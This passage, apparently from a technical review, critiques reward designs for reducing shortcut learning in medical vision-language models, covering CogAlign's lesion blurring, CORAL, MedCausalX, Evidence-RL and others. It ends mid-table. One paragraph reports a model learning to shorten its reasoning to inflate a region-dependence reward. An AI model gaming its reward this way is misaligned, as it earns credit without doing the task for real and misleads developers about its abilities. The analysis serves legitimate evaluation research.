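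The blur is Gaussian, so each new pixel is a weighted average of the pixels around it, with nearer ones counting more. The number $\sigma$ determines how far the average reaches. At the centre of a square lesion 100 pixels wide, 98% of the blurred colour comes from the lesion if $\sigma$ is 20 pixels, but only 15% if $\sigma$ is 100 pixels. A weak blur would therefore turn a red ulcer into a slightly softer red patch. Zheng and colleagues describe their blur as "high-intensity" but don't give $\sigma$, so readers can't work out how much of a lesion survives.

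The erased image gets the label "normal" and a matching description of a normal finding. This label is wrong if the lesion is still visible, which can happen even with a more elaborate tool than a blur. When Gurram and colleagues filled in lesions with LaMa, their gastroenterologist still saw the finding on 3 of the 7 erased colonoscopy images. If a lesion is still visible in a CogAlign training image, the reward penalises the model for reporting it. The same happens if an image shows two lesions and the mask covers only one. The CogAlign paper doesn't explain how it handled images with several diagnoses.

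The blur also leaves a smooth patch that ordinary images don't have, so the model may learn to answer "normal" when it detects the patch. Suppose the training set has 100 images with a lesion and bubbles, and 100 healthy images with neither. We add a copy of each lesion image with the lesion blurred out and the label "normal". We also add 100 control edits, which show the lesion, the bubbles and a smooth patch elsewhere, and keep the original diagnosis as their label. The table shows how often three rules give the right answer.

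| Report disease if the image shows | Original images | With erased images added | With control edits added too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubbles | 100% | 67% | 75% |
| Bubbles and no smooth patch | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| A lesion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding the erased images makes the plain bubble rule fail, but a model can still ignore the lesion and get everything right by combining the bubbles with traces of editing. Only control edits rule this out, and CogAlign's training doesn't include them. In Gurram and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with erasures alone reported 43.2% of 125 intact lesions as absent after an unfamiliar edit elsewhere in the image, compared with 16.0% when the training also included control edits.

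### Three rewards

The GRPO stage scores each answer with three rewards, which add up to at most 4 points:

- The format reward is 1 if the answer contains all three required section headings and 0 otherwise.
- The clinical cognition reward is the share of nine keywords that appear in the answer. A language model picks the keywords from the reference description beforehand, three for each section.
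- The diagnostic consistency reward is 2 if the final diagnosis matches the label and 0 otherwise. This is an ordinary correctness reward with a weight of 2.

Among answers with the same format, a correct diagnosis always scores higher than a wrong one. An answer with the correct diagnosis and no keywords gets 3 points, while one with the wrong diagnosis and all nine keywords gets 2.

The keyword check is crude because it only matches words. If "ulceration" is a keyword, the model gets the point for writing "no ulceration" but not for using a synonym. Three of the nine keywords come from the section on location and imaging conditions, so a model can match them without examining the lesion. The reward still seems useful, because when Zheng and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell and the descriptions often became vague and formulaic.

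Each erased copy is a separate training image with its own label. GRPO compares only answers to the same image, and none of the rewards compares the model's answers on an original image with its answers on the erased copy.

### One group of eight answers

Suppose blurring has erased the polyp from an image, so the correct answer is now "normal". The model writes eight answers, of which two conclude "normal" and six conclude "polyp". If all eight have the same format score and the same number of keywords, only the diagnosis reward differs. As in the earlier example, each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The diagnosis reward's weight of 2 makes no difference here, because doubling the reward also doubles the standard deviation, but it does matter when the other rewards vary within the group.

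If all eight answers conclude "polyp", they all get a diagnosis reward of 0, and the model learns nothing from this reward. This happens more often the more confident the model is in its shortcut, so GRPO has fewer chances to correct a firmly established one. If the model answers "normal" 20% of the time, all eight answers are "polyp" in 17% of groups. This rises to 66% of groups if it answers "normal" 5% of the time, and to 92% if it does so 1% of the time.

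SFT on the same erased images would not have this problem, because the reference answer would contain "normal" even if the model never produced it. A "normal" token with a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the loss, and the training signal to raise that probability is close to its strongest. But CogAlign introduces the erased images only in the GRPO stage, after 400 steps of SFT in which a shortcut could form.

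The keyword reward can still affect training when all eight diagnoses are wrong. Suppose four of the "polyp" answers contain five keywords from the normal description and the other four contain three. The rewards differ by only 0.22, but dividing by the standard deviation turns this into advantages of +1 and −1. Training then favours the answers that describe healthier-looking tissue, even though they still conclude "polyp". Because the model writes its diagnosis after the description, this could eventually make it conclude "normal" more often. It could also teach the model to write descriptions that contradict its diagnoses.

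The GRPO stage is short, at 200 steps. It uses a learning rate of one millionth, a hundredth of the rate used for SFT, and a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The paper doesn't report how many of the training images had their lesions erased.

### What Theorem 2 leaves out

Zheng and colleagues support the use of erased images with Theorem 2, which uses the same simplified model as Theorem 1. That model adds up a lesion contribution and a background contribution and converts the sum into a probability of disease, $f$. Theorem 2 adds a penalty to the usual loss $\mathcal{L}$:

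$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_{\text{cf}})^2\right]$$

The penalty is the average squared probability of disease that the model assigns to erased images, and $\lambda$ is its weight. According to the theorem, the model's sensitivity to the background goes to zero as $\lambda$ grows without limit.

According to the proof, a very large $\lambda$ forces the probability of disease on erased images to zero, and therefore forces the background contribution $w_e^\top\phi_e$ to zero too. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because the logistic function turns a score of 0 into a probability of 50%. A probability of 1% requires a score of about −4.6, and the probability approaches zero only as the score falls without limit. In a model where only the background contributes to the score of an erased image, the background would have to count strongly against disease.

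The two-number example from the discussion of Theorem 1 shows the difference. The background feature is +3 in nine out of ten diseased images and −3 in the tenth. Erasing the lesion sets the lesion feature to 0, so the penalty depends only on the background weight $w_e$:

$$0.9\,\sigma(3w_e)^2 + 0.1\,\sigma(-3w_e)^2$$

The penalty is 0.25 when the background weight is zero, and it is smallest, at 0.09, when the weight is about −0.73, where $\sigma(3w_e)$ is 0.1. As $\lambda$ grows, the background weight therefore approaches −0.73 instead of zero. The model still uses the background, but it now treats bubbles as a sign of health, because in the erased images bubbles usually go with the label "normal". The lesion weight can grow enough to make up for this, so the model may still diagnose well.

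A more serious gap is that the penalty applies only to images without the lesion. A model could report disease only when it detects both a lesion and a familiar background. Suppose its score starts at −15, and a lesion and a familiar background each add 10:

| Image | Score | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion, familiar background | +5 | 99.3% |
| Lesion erased, familiar background | −5 | 0.7% |
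| Lesion, unfamiliar background | −5 | 0.7% |
| No lesion, unfamiliar background | −15 | Almost 0% |

This model has a penalty of only 0.00004, and larger numbers would bring the penalty as close to zero as we like. Yet the model would miss almost every lesion at a hospital whose images look different. The theorem's formula has no constant term like the −15, but a feature that is always 1 has the same effect. The ordinary loss would correct the rule if the training set had enough lesions on unfamiliar backgrounds. If it has too few, someone has to create images that keep the lesion and change the background.

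The penalty rules out the simplest shortcut, diagnosing disease from the background alone. A model that did this would still assign a high probability of disease after the lesion was erased, so its penalty would be large. This supports the basic idea behind the method, but it is much weaker than the claim in the theorem.

CogAlign's algorithm also doesn't contain this penalty. It applies a correctness reward to altered data. Nothing in it corresponds to a $\lambda$ that grows without limit, though the share of erased images in training comes closest. So a proof about $\mathcal{J}$, even if it were correct, would not carry over directly to the trained models.

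### How much accuracy improved

Zheng and colleagues applied the method to three sizes of Qwen3-VL, with about 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The table gives each model's accuracy on all 4,779 test images, with image counts calculated from the reported percentages.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After SFT | After GRPO (CogAlign) | Change in the GRPO stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 16.05% | 54.49% | 57.40% | +2.91 points (139 images) |
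| 4B | 30.03% | 61.98% | 64.05% | +2.07 points (99 images) |
| 8B | 35.30% | 66.31% | 67.67% | +1.36 points (65 images) |

SFT produced most of the improvement. For the 8B model, it added 1,482 correct answers and the GRPO stage added 65, so about 96% of the total gain came before the model trained on any erased images. GRPO improved larger models less, partly because they had fewer errors left, but it also removed a smaller share of those errors (6.4% at 2B, 5.4% at 4B and 4.0% at 8B).

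Of the 65 additional correct answers at 8B, 39 were on SEE-AI, 12 on Kvasir-Capsule, 11 on HyperKvasir, 2 on CrohnIPI and 1 on GastroVision. The number of correct answers on GastroVision rose by one at every model size.

The paper also compares CogAlign with larger general models, the best of which, Qwen3-VL-Plus, scored 41.16%. CogAlign's lead over them is weak evidence that erased images help, because the general models were not fine-tuned on these collections and the 8B model reached 66.31% with SFT alone. Two medical models, Hulu-Med-4B and Hulu-Med-7B, scored below 9%. A prediction counts only if it matches the label exactly, so some of these low scores may be due more to unfamiliarity with the labels than to an inability to detect the disease.

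### How certain is the gain of 65 images?

The paper gives no confidence intervals. Treating the two 8B results as coming from separate sets of 4,779 images gives a 95% interval of −0.5 to +3.2 percentage points for the difference. This interval includes zero, but it is probably too wide because both models were tested on the same images.

A better calculation uses only the images on which one model was right and the other wrong. If the GRPO stage corrected $b$ answers and made $c$ right answers wrong, then $b-c=65$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{b+c}$. The paper doesn't report $b$ and $c$. If $b+c$ were 400, the interval would be 65 ± 39 images, or about 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points. The interval would include zero only if $b+c$ were more than about 1,100, nearly a quarter of the test set. That seems unlikely after such a short and cautious training stage.

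This calculation treats the images as independent, so it understates the uncertainty if hundreds of them are frames from the same few patients. It also ignores the randomness of training, because the paper reports no repeat runs. When Gurram and colleagues trained MedScope-4B with three random seeds, it reported a finding on 7.6%, 17.0% and 9.0% of the same unedited lesion-free images. Their training and test were different, so CogAlign's results may not vary by the same amount, but this variation shows why a single run isn't enough to establish a gain of 1.4 points.

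The consistency of the results is better evidence that the gain is real. All three models improved on all five collections, which makes 15 improvements in 15 comparisons. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because the models were tested on the same images, and several of the improvements amount to a single image. Still, random variation alone would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

### Several diagnoses in one image

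For the 235 images with more than one diagnosis, an answer counts as correct only if it names every diagnosis and no others. The 8B model improved from 25 correct answers (10.64%) to 32 (13.62%). The 2B model improved from 18 to 19, and the 4B model from 24 to 25.

Zheng and colleagues say the result confirms that their training makes the model examine the whole surface instead of relying on one feature. A net gain of seven images is too small to support such a broad conclusion. If the 8B model corrected ten wrong answers but got three wrong that it had previously gotten right, a simple sign test would give a p-value of 0.09. If it corrected seven and made no new errors, the result would be significant (p = 0.016). Even then, the model would get about 86% of these images wrong.

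It is also unclear why erased images should help with images that show two diseases, since they teach the model to withhold a diagnosis when the lesion is gone rather than to find a second disease.

### Simulated spots and an image full of bubbles

Zheng and colleagues used a test with artificial spots to show the weakness of SFT. In that test, the CogAlign models lost less accuracy than the SFT-only models at all three sizes, which is the paper's most direct evidence that the GRPO stage made the models more robust. The spots imitate bubbles and reflections, which are common in real endoscopy, so the result could be useful in practice.

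The paper reports only the loss of accuracy when spots were added, not which wrong answers the models gave, so the result doesn't show that the models stopped using bubbles as a shortcut. A model that had learned that bubbles indicate erosion should report erosion when spots are added to a normal image. Besides hiding part of the lesion, the spots could have lowered accuracy by making the image look unlike anything in the training set.

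An example in the paper has the same problem. The image shows an erosion among bubbles and bile-stained mucus. The 8B model trained with SFT alone answered "normal", while CogAlign found the erosion. The paper attributes the wrong answer to the bubbles and the improvement to the counterfactual stage. However, the erased images train a model to answer "normal" even when the background looks suspicious, and the SFT model's mistake was to answer "normal" too readily. A simpler explanation for the improvement would be more training on ordinary lesion images, with a reward for the correct diagnosis.

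### Blur or a white mask

In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues covered the lesions with solid white patches instead of blurring them. Models trained with blurred lesions were consistently more accurate. The researchers suggest that the sharp edges of a white patch look unnatural and disrupt training.

A white patch also makes an erased image easy to recognise, so a model could learn within a few steps that white patches mean "normal". All eight answers in a group would then be correct, and the model would learn nothing more from the diagnosis reward on these images. The blur is harder to detect, so the model may take longer to learn to use it as a cue.

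This is the only experiment in the paper that changes the erased images and keeps the rest of the training the same. Blurring gave higher accuracy than white patches, so the erased images must have had some effect in at least one of the two versions. But we can't tell whether blurred images help or white patches do harm. White patches would still give lower accuracy if training with blurred images were only as accurate as training without any erased images.

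### What caused the gain?

The CogAlign models had 200 more training steps than the models with SFT alone, learned from their own answers instead of reference texts, received three rewards, and trained on erased images. Any of these differences could have raised accuracy. For example, a correctness reward on unedited images can improve a model that already gets many of them right.

In ablations that removed one component at a time, accuracy fell without the diagnosis reward and also without the keyword reward, which suggests that both contribute. But the erased images stayed in the training each time, so the ablations don't show how much the images themselves contributed. The paper also doesn't report a model that received the erased images during SFT, a comparison that would show whether reinforcement learning is needed.

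We can therefore credit the gain to the GRPO stage as a whole, though longer SFT might have achieved some of it, but not to the erased images specifically. The gain also doesn't show that the models use the background less. The test images come from the same five collections as the training images, so a background cue that predicted the label in training probably still predicts it in the test. A model that stopped using such a cue could lose accuracy on this test while becoming more reliable at another hospital.

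The paper also gives no separate figures for normal and diseased images, so its overall accuracy doesn't show which kinds of errors became rarer. Training on many images labelled "normal" might make a model more likely to give that answer. The 65 additional correct answers could be the result of 100 fewer false alarms and 35 more missed lesions, or of improvements on both kinds of images.

To find out whether the GRPO stage made the model's answers depend more on the lesion, researchers would have to test the SFT and CogAlign models on the same erased images and matching control edits. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) uses similar edits to test VLMs that answer questions about diabetic macular oedema, a disease of the retina. It hides the region the question is about and, separately, a random region of the same size. It then measures how much each edit weakens the model's preference for the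 original answer and subtracts the effect of hiding the random region.

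## Which other rewards have been tried, and what did each change?

Unlike CogAlign, some groups have added a reward that compares a model's answers on an original image and its erased copy. Others have rewarded consistent reasoning instead. All of these groups start from a correctness reward, which has its own effects.

### Rewarding only the correct answer

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar and colleagues, March 2026) tested the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two models that another group had trained from it with a correctness reward. One was trained on about 23,000 medical questions without images, and the other on image questions from PMC-VQA, a collection built from figures in medical papers. Each model answered 400 questions, 100 from each of four benchmarks, both with the right image and with a random one.

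Training on image questions raised accuracy from 56.5% to 58.8%, but the share of answers that changed with the image fell from 48.2% to 39.8%. Training on text alone changed both measures little, leaving accuracy at 56.2% and the share of changed answers at 50.0%.

Accuracy rose by nine questions out of 400, which could easily be chance. The number of changed answers fell by 34. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the 95% interval for that drop is about 1.5 to 15 percentage points, so it is probably real. But the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses the image less. Training may have made the model more confident, and so less likely to switch answers for trivial reasons.

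The results on PMC-VQA are harder to explain that way. Accuracy rose from 50% to 57% with the right image, and from 25% (chance for four options) to 44% with a random one. The model must have learned something about the wording of the questions or options that helps whatever the image shows. It still did 13 points better with the right image, so it hadn't stopped using images altogether.

A second group, Jiang, Wang and colleagues, saw a similar trend during training (*Act as you think*, 2026). As the accuracy reward rose, the model used the image less and gave more answers that contradicted its own reasoning. The effect was strongest for retinal photographs and ultrasound, which the original model understood poorly. We would expect this if a model earns more reward by using a shortcut than by reading the lesion poorly.

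### Does reinforcement learning generalise better than fine-tuning?

Supporters of reinforcement learning argue that models trained with it generalize to new kinds of images better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), because they don't learn by copying reference answers. They usually cite Med-R1 and MedVLM-R1, two early medical VLMs trained with reinforcement learning. If they are right, a correctness reward might reduce some shortcuts even while it strengthens language priors.

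Jiang and colleagues provide some support. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on their own collection of medical questions and tested it on OmniMedVQA, which covers eight types of image and doesn't overlap with the training data. Accuracy was 66.1% before training, 60.7% after SFT and 69.2% after reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning included two extra rewards. Their test on 3D scans, which none of the models had trained on, is a fairer comparison because it includes GRPO without those rewards. SFT scored 28.3%, ordinary GRPO 32.2% and GRPO with the extra rewards 34.6%.

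In *When Models Learn to Ask Why*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested Med-R1 and MedVLM-R1, both trained with reinforcement learning, on three specialised datasets that neither had trained on. Med-R1 averaged 43.9% and MedVLM-R1 averaged 49.1%, while InternVL-2, a general model, averaged 49.2%. Reinforcement learning therefore didn't guarantee an advantage on unfamiliar images. The comparison didn't include versions trained with supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show which kind of training generalises better.

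In *Think Before You Locate*, Dukre, Kolli and colleagues (2026) studied a different task, in which a model draws a box around a structure or a change in a series of scans. For a 4B model, SFT on answers with written reasoning beat SFT on answers alone by 3.56 points in how well the boxes overlapped with the correct ones. Adding GRPO gained another 0.37 points on the benchmark, but less than 0.1 in development runs with three random seeds. Most of CogAlign's improvement also came from SFT. A reward for box overlap is harder to earn by relying on the background than a reward for naming a disease, so GRPO's small gain here may not apply to diagnosis.

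### CORAL: a bonus for changing the answer

In July 2026, several of the researchers behind *Beyond Accuracy* proposed a remedy. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, introduced CORAL, a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with GRPO and this reward:

$$r = \mathbf{1}\left[\hat a(x) = a^*\right] + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}\left[\hat a(x) \neq \hat a(x^-)\right]$$

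Here $\hat a(x)$ is the model's answer for the original image, $a^*$ is the correct answer, and $\hat a(x^-)$ is the model's answer to the same question for a similar image with a different label. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5.

The bonus depends only on whether the two answers differ. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for the original image and "no" for the similar one:

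| Answer on the original | Answer on the similar image | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (correct) | No (correct) | 1.5 |
| Yes (correct) | Yes (wrong) | 1 |
| No (wrong) | Yes (wrong) | 0.5 |
| No (wrong) | No (correct) | 0 |

A model that gets both images wrong earns more than one that gets only the similar image right. A correct answer on the original still earns at least 1, so the bonus can't make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. But if a group contains no correct answer, the rewards differ only by the bonus. Suppose the correct option is A, the model answers B on the similar image, and its eight answers on the original are four Bs and four Cs. The Bs earn 0 and the Cs earn 0.5, which GRPO converts into advantages of −1 and +1. Training then pushes the model strongly towards C, even though C is also wrong.

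The bonus also has no effect on a firmly established shortcut. If the model answers A every time on both images, and A is correct for the original, all eight answers earn a reward of 1, so their advantages are zero.

The method for choosing similar images has a further problem. For each training image, a program picked the most similar-looking image with a different recorded answer, but the two images didn't have to share the same question. An X-ray with the answer "yes" to a question about an enlarged heart could be paired with one whose "no" refers to a fracture. If both hearts were enlarged, the bonus would reward the model for changing a correct answer. Some pairs had the maximum similarity of 1.00, so they may be the same image used for two questions.

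The table compares CORAL with the original model and the version trained on PMC-VQA with a correctness reward alone, using the same 400 questions.

| Measure | Original model | Correctness reward | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the right image | 56.5% | 58.8% | 63.3% |
| Accuracy with a shuffled image | 43.8% | 48.8% | 46.8% |
| Accuracy with a grey image | 43.5% | 46.3% | 51.0% |
| Accuracy with no image | 34.5% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
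| Answers that changed after shuffling | 48.2% | 39.8% | 30.2% |

CORAL's accuracy was 6.7 points higher than the original model's (95% interval 0.75 to 12.5). Without an image, its advantage was 16.3 points, so much of what it learned doesn't depend on seeing the image. Part of the gain may also come from CORAL's short, direct answers. The paper suggests that CORAL improved on PMC-VQA because its correct answers were easier to extract.

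CORAL did worse than both other models on the measure closest to what the bonus rewards, as its paper reports. This is easy to miss because the two papers define "image sensitivity" in opposite directions. The March paper uses the share of answers that changed, so higher is better, while the July paper uses the share that stayed the same, so lower is better. CORAL's 69.8% therefore looks like an improvement on the earlier 39.8%, but it is 30.2% on the March scale.

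The papers also describe the shuffling differently. The March paper describes swapping in another image from the same benchmark, while the July paper describes cutting the image into patches and rearranging them. Yet the accuracy and image-sensitivity figures for the three models in both papers match almost exactly. Two such different edits would be very unlikely to produce such similar figures, so one of the descriptions is probably wrong, and we can't be sure which edit the 30.2% refers to.

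The main evidence that CORAL uses images better is a drop, from 14.0% to 6.0%, in the share of questions a model answers incorrectly with the correct image but correctly with a shuffled one. But CORAL also changes its answers less often when the image is shuffled, which would tend to lower this share anyway. In the original model, 29% of changed answers went from wrong to right. CORAL changed 30.2% of its answers, so at the same rate the share would have been 8.8%. About two thirds of the drop could therefore be due to CORAL changing fewer answers.

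CORAL's training pairs came from PathVQA, PMC-VQA and SLAKE, which are also three of its four test benchmarks. On the fourth, VQA-RAD, accuracy rose by 6 points, with an interval from −6 to +18. Zafar and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on the same pairs without the bonus, so familiarity with the benchmarks and the ordinary correctness reward could explain the whole gain.

### MedCausalX: rewarding consistent reasoning

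Lin and colleagues focus on the written reasoning. Their model, MedCausalX, locates the anatomy, describes the abnormality and then gives a diagnosis. To teach it to correct mistakes, they created flawed examples by shifting the boxes that mark anatomical structures by up to 50 pixels, resizing them by up to 20%, or attaching the wrong abnormality to the right place. Each training text contains a flawed chain of reasoning, followed by a marker that starts a check, the corrected chain and the answer.

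After SFT on these texts, the model is trained with preference optimisation, which favours corrected reasoning over flawed reasoning, and then with GRPO. The GRPO reward is the sum of scores for a correct answer, the right format and consistency. GPT-4o scores consistency by judging whether each step follows from the one before and whether the check fixed the mistake.

On four medical question benchmarks, the 32B version of MedCausalX had a hallucination rate of 36.4%, compared with 47.1% for MedVLM-R1. The hallucination rate is the share of things mentioned in an answer that appear in neither the image nor the reference. MedCausalX's accuracy was 81.2%, compared with 79.1% for MedVLM-R1.

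In the ablations on chest X-ray reports, the model's score for identifying the right regions rose from 35.0% before training to 58.3% after SFT, 78.3% after preference optimisation and 81.1% after GRPO. GRPO, the stage with the consistency reward, therefore added 2.8 of the 46.1 points gained. The ablations don't include the hallucination rate, so we can't tell which part of the training lowered it.

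Another ablation makes the consistency reward look more important. Average accuracy on the four question benchmarks was 73.0% with the correctness reward alone, 68.7% with the consistency reward alone and 81.2% with both weighted equally. But the correctness-only version scored well below Med-R1 (78.4%) and MedVLM-R1 (79.1%), which Lin and colleagues ran on the same 32B base model. The correctness-only version may have been poorly tuned, in which case the 8.2-point gain from adding the consistency reward overstates its benefit.

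For shortcut learning, the main limitation is that the reward doesn't involve testing the model on an altered image. The shifted boxes and flawed chains are in the training texts, and the GRPO reward depends only on the model's text and the correct label. As with CogAlign's written descriptions, a background cue could prompt the model to describe a lesion it hasn't detected. The model would still get the full reward for correctness and consistency if its steps followed from one another and its diagnosis matched the label.

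MedCausalX's lower hallucination rate suggests that its descriptions match the images better than MedVLM-R1's do. That is useful, but a model can describe a lesion accurately and still base its diagnosis on something else.

### When a bonus cancels out

Jiang and colleagues use a reward that combines a judge with a test on noisy images. A correct answer earns 0.8 points, and an answer that follows from the model's reasoning earns 0.1, with GPT-4o as the judge. A further 0.1 is meant to reward use of the image. The researchers add noise to copies of the images and compare the model's accuracy on the clean and noisy versions. If accuracy across the batch is more than 30 percentage points higher on the clean images, every correct answer on a clean image earns the extra 0.1.

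Noise over the whole picture hides the background along with the lesion, as a blank image does, so a model that relies on bubbles could also get the bonus.

GRPO may remove most of the bonus's effect. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* that a bonus shared by all the correct answers in a group has almost no effect. It largely cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as does the weight of 2 on CogAlign's diagnosis reward.

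As Jiang and colleagues describe it, the image bonus has this form, so its only remaining effect would be to slightly reduce the relative weight of the judge's score. Yet they report that adding the bonus to a correctness reward improved results on all their benchmarks. Either their code differs from the description, or something else, such as variation between training runs, produced the improvement.

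Du and colleagues avoid the problem by also training on the model's answers to altered videos. Their method, CRPO, flips a video left to right or plays it backwards. Before training, a language model classifies each question by whether the edit should change its answer. If the question is about the direction of movement, CRPO rewards an answer on the altered video that differs from the original correct answer. If the question is about an object's colour, CRPO rewards the original correct answer.

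The colour questions serve the same purpose as control edits, because a model that changes its answer whenever a video looks edited loses reward on them. CRPO improved results on pairs of videos that differ only in their movement or order, including videos with rearranged segments, an edit not used in training. CogAlign also trains directly on answers to altered images, so its reward doesn't cancel in this way.

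### Evidence-RL: comparing regions

*Evidence-RL* (August 2026) describes the only reward in this group that compares one region of an image with others. The researchers used everyday photographs in which objects were already marked with boxes. For each answer $y$ that the model gives to question $q$ about image $I$, they replace the visual tokens in a region $\Omega$ with the average of neighbouring ones. They then measure $s(\Omega)$, the resulting fall in the answer's log-probability, which is the same quantity that Lu and colleagues compute for a covered region.

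The researchers do this for the region that should contain the evidence and for three other regions of the same size, and turn the results into a margin between −1 and 1:

$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{s(\Omega_{\text{evidence}}) - \mathrm{mean}(s_{\text{other}})}{\mathrm{std}(s_{\text{other}}) + \epsilon}\right)$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The margin is positive if the answer depends more on the evidence region than on the other regions, which are edited as controls.

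Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.80 on the intact image, and neutralising each of three other regions in turn lowers this to 0.75, 0.72 and 0.70. If neutralising the evidence region lowers it to 0.40, the margin is very close to 1. But if neutralising the evidence region lowers the probability only to 0.70, the same as for one of the other regions, the margin is still above 0.7. With only three regions for comparison, a small difference can look like strong dependence on the evidence region.

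The reward combines the margin with a score for the answer:

$$R = R_{\text{ans}}\cdot\tfrac12\left(1+\tanh\frac{m}{0.2}\right) + 0.1\,m$$

If $R_{\text{ans}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula gives these rewards:

| Answer | Margin +0.5 | Margin −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.043 | −0.043 |
| Wrong | 0.050 | −0.050 |

A wrong answer with a margin of +0.5 earns more than a correct answer with a margin of −0.5. Correctness therefore doesn't dominate the reward when the margin is clearly negative, although the paper describes it as the dominant part. $R_{\text{ans}}$ is a mixture of two scores based on the model's probabilities, so the actual rewards differ from those in this example.

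The method is meant to penalise correct answers that rely on the wrong part of the image. In medicine, however, a model that recognises a brain tumour partly from displaced tissue could lose most of its reward if the box covers only the tumour.

The researchers compared this reward with a correctness reward on Qwen3.5-9B, using the same 15,314 training examples and 2,000 steps. The table shows four of the nine benchmarks and the overall average.

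| Benchmark | Before training | Correctness reward | Evidence-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLMsAreBlind (simple shapes) | 46.4% | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| FREAK (images that contradict expectations) | 10.0% | 18.7% | 23.1% |
| HallusionBench (illusions and misleading questions) | 47.2% | 57.9% | 78.1% |
| MMMU (university-level questions) | 66.2% | 36.0% | 75.7% |
| Average of all nine | 62.5% | 61.2% | 73.8% |

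This is much better evidence for an added reward than CORAL has, because the data and amount of training were the same. Three repeat runs of Evidence-RL also gave similar scores. But not all of the 12.6-point lead comes from better use of images. About a third of it comes from MMMU, where training with the correctness reward lowered the model's score by 30 points. A drop that large suggests that the training damaged some general ability or the way the model presents its answers. On VLMsAreBlind, which tests basic vision, the correctness reward did almost as well as Evidence-RL.

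FREAK is closer to a test of language priors. One of its images shows a rolling pin with a single handle, and a model that relies on what rolling pins usually look like will count two. The correctness reward alone produced about two thirds of the improvement on FREAK, and Evidence-RL added another 4.4 points.

How much Evidence-RL helps depends on the model. It improved Qwen3.5-9B by an average of 11.3 points over the untrained version, but improved Qwen3-VL-8B, which Zheng and colleagues used to build the largest CogAlign, by only 1.3.

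To check that the margin responds to the right region, the researchers used the box of a random object as the evidence region, and the average margin fell from 0.268 to 0.015. In another experiment, the margin covered the written reasoning instead of just the final answer, and the model learned to raise its average score by leaving out words that didn't depend on the region. Its reasoning on counting questions shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 in the standard version. It earned more reward in training than the standard version but scored slightly lower on the benchmarks.

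### PAPO, CFPO and MMedPO

PAPO, another method for general images, masks random parts of the picture and rewards the model for making different predictions on the masked copy. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CFPO*, edit the model's internal representation instead. They find the parts of the image to which the question's words give unusually high attention weights, and replace their content with an average over the image. Training then rewards a difference between the predictions with and without that content, using the estimate

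$$r - \ln r - 1$$

where $r$ is the probability of the model's answer with the content intact, divided by its probability without it. If removing the content lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the estimate is 0.90. If removing it raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.9, the estimate is still 0.43, although the content was counting against the answer.

A 3B model averaged 53.9% accuracy across ten benchmarks when trained with GRPO, 54.6% with PAPO and 55.3% with CFPO. When DAPO, a variant of GRPO, replaced it, the averages were 55.6% for DAPO alone, 57.2% with PAPO and 58.5% with CFPO. The paper's headline gains for CFPO, 3.17% and 6.25%, are relative improvements over ordinary training and correspond to 1.4 and 2.9 percentage points.

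*Evidence-RL* retrained PAPO on Qwen3.5-9B and got far worse results. The retrained model began to repeat itself, often until it ran out of tokens, and averaged 41.1%, about 21 points below the untrained model. Rewarding a difference in predictions can evidently destabilise training.

Neither method checks that the removed content is the right evidence. If a model diagnoses erosions from bubbles, the bubbles may well receive the most attention. CFPO would then remove the bubbles and, because the prediction changes, reward the model for depending on them.

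MMedPO, a preference method for medical VLMs, comes closer to lesion erasure. It adds noise to the lesion region to create the rejected side of some preference pairs. This targets the lesion directly, but as with CogAlign's blur, a model could learn to respond to traces of the edit rather than to the lesion.

### How the rewards compare

CogAlign is included for comparison. "Control" means an edit or question that penalises a model for reacting to any change at all.

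| Method | What it alters | What it rewards | Control | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward (Zafar and colleagues) | Nothing | Correct answer | None | Medical questions with right, random and grey images |
| CogAlign | Lesion, by blurring | Correct diagnosis, keywords and format | None | Endoscopy accuracy, artificial spots |
| CORAL | Whole image, by swapping | Correct answer, changed answer | None | Medical questions with right, shuffled, grey and missing images |
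| MedCausalX | Boxes and reasoning in the training texts | Correct answer, format, consistent steps | None | Medical accuracy, hallucination, localisation |
| Jiang and colleagues | Whole image, with noise | Correct answer, lower accuracy under noise, answer that fits the reasoning | None | Medical accuracy, including unfamiliar image types |
| CRPO | Video direction or order | Correct answer, change only when the edit matters | Questions the edit doesn't affect | General video benchmarks |
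| Evidence-RL | Marked region | Correct answer that depends on the region | Three other regions of equal size | General image benchmarks |
| PAPO | Random parts of the image | Correct answer, changed predictions | None | General image benchmarks |
| CFPO | Parts with the most attention | Correct answer, changed predictions | None | General image benchmarks |

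## What happens if the background is changed and the lesion kept?

Erasing lesions teaches a model to output "absent" when the lesion is gone, but not to keep outputting "present" when a lesion appears in unfamiliar surroundings. Changing the background while keeping the lesion and the label addresses this gap. Several groups have trained image classifiers on such edits. Some of these classifiers relied less on the background afterward, but they didn't necessarily detect disease much better.

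### Why training needs both edits

Suppose all diseased images in a training set show bubbles and none of the healthy ones do. The table shows how four rules classify the original images and the two kinds of edited image.

| Image | Correct answer | Bubbles | Lesion and bubbles | Lesion or bubbles | Lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: lesion, bubbles | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
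| Original: no lesion, no bubbles | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
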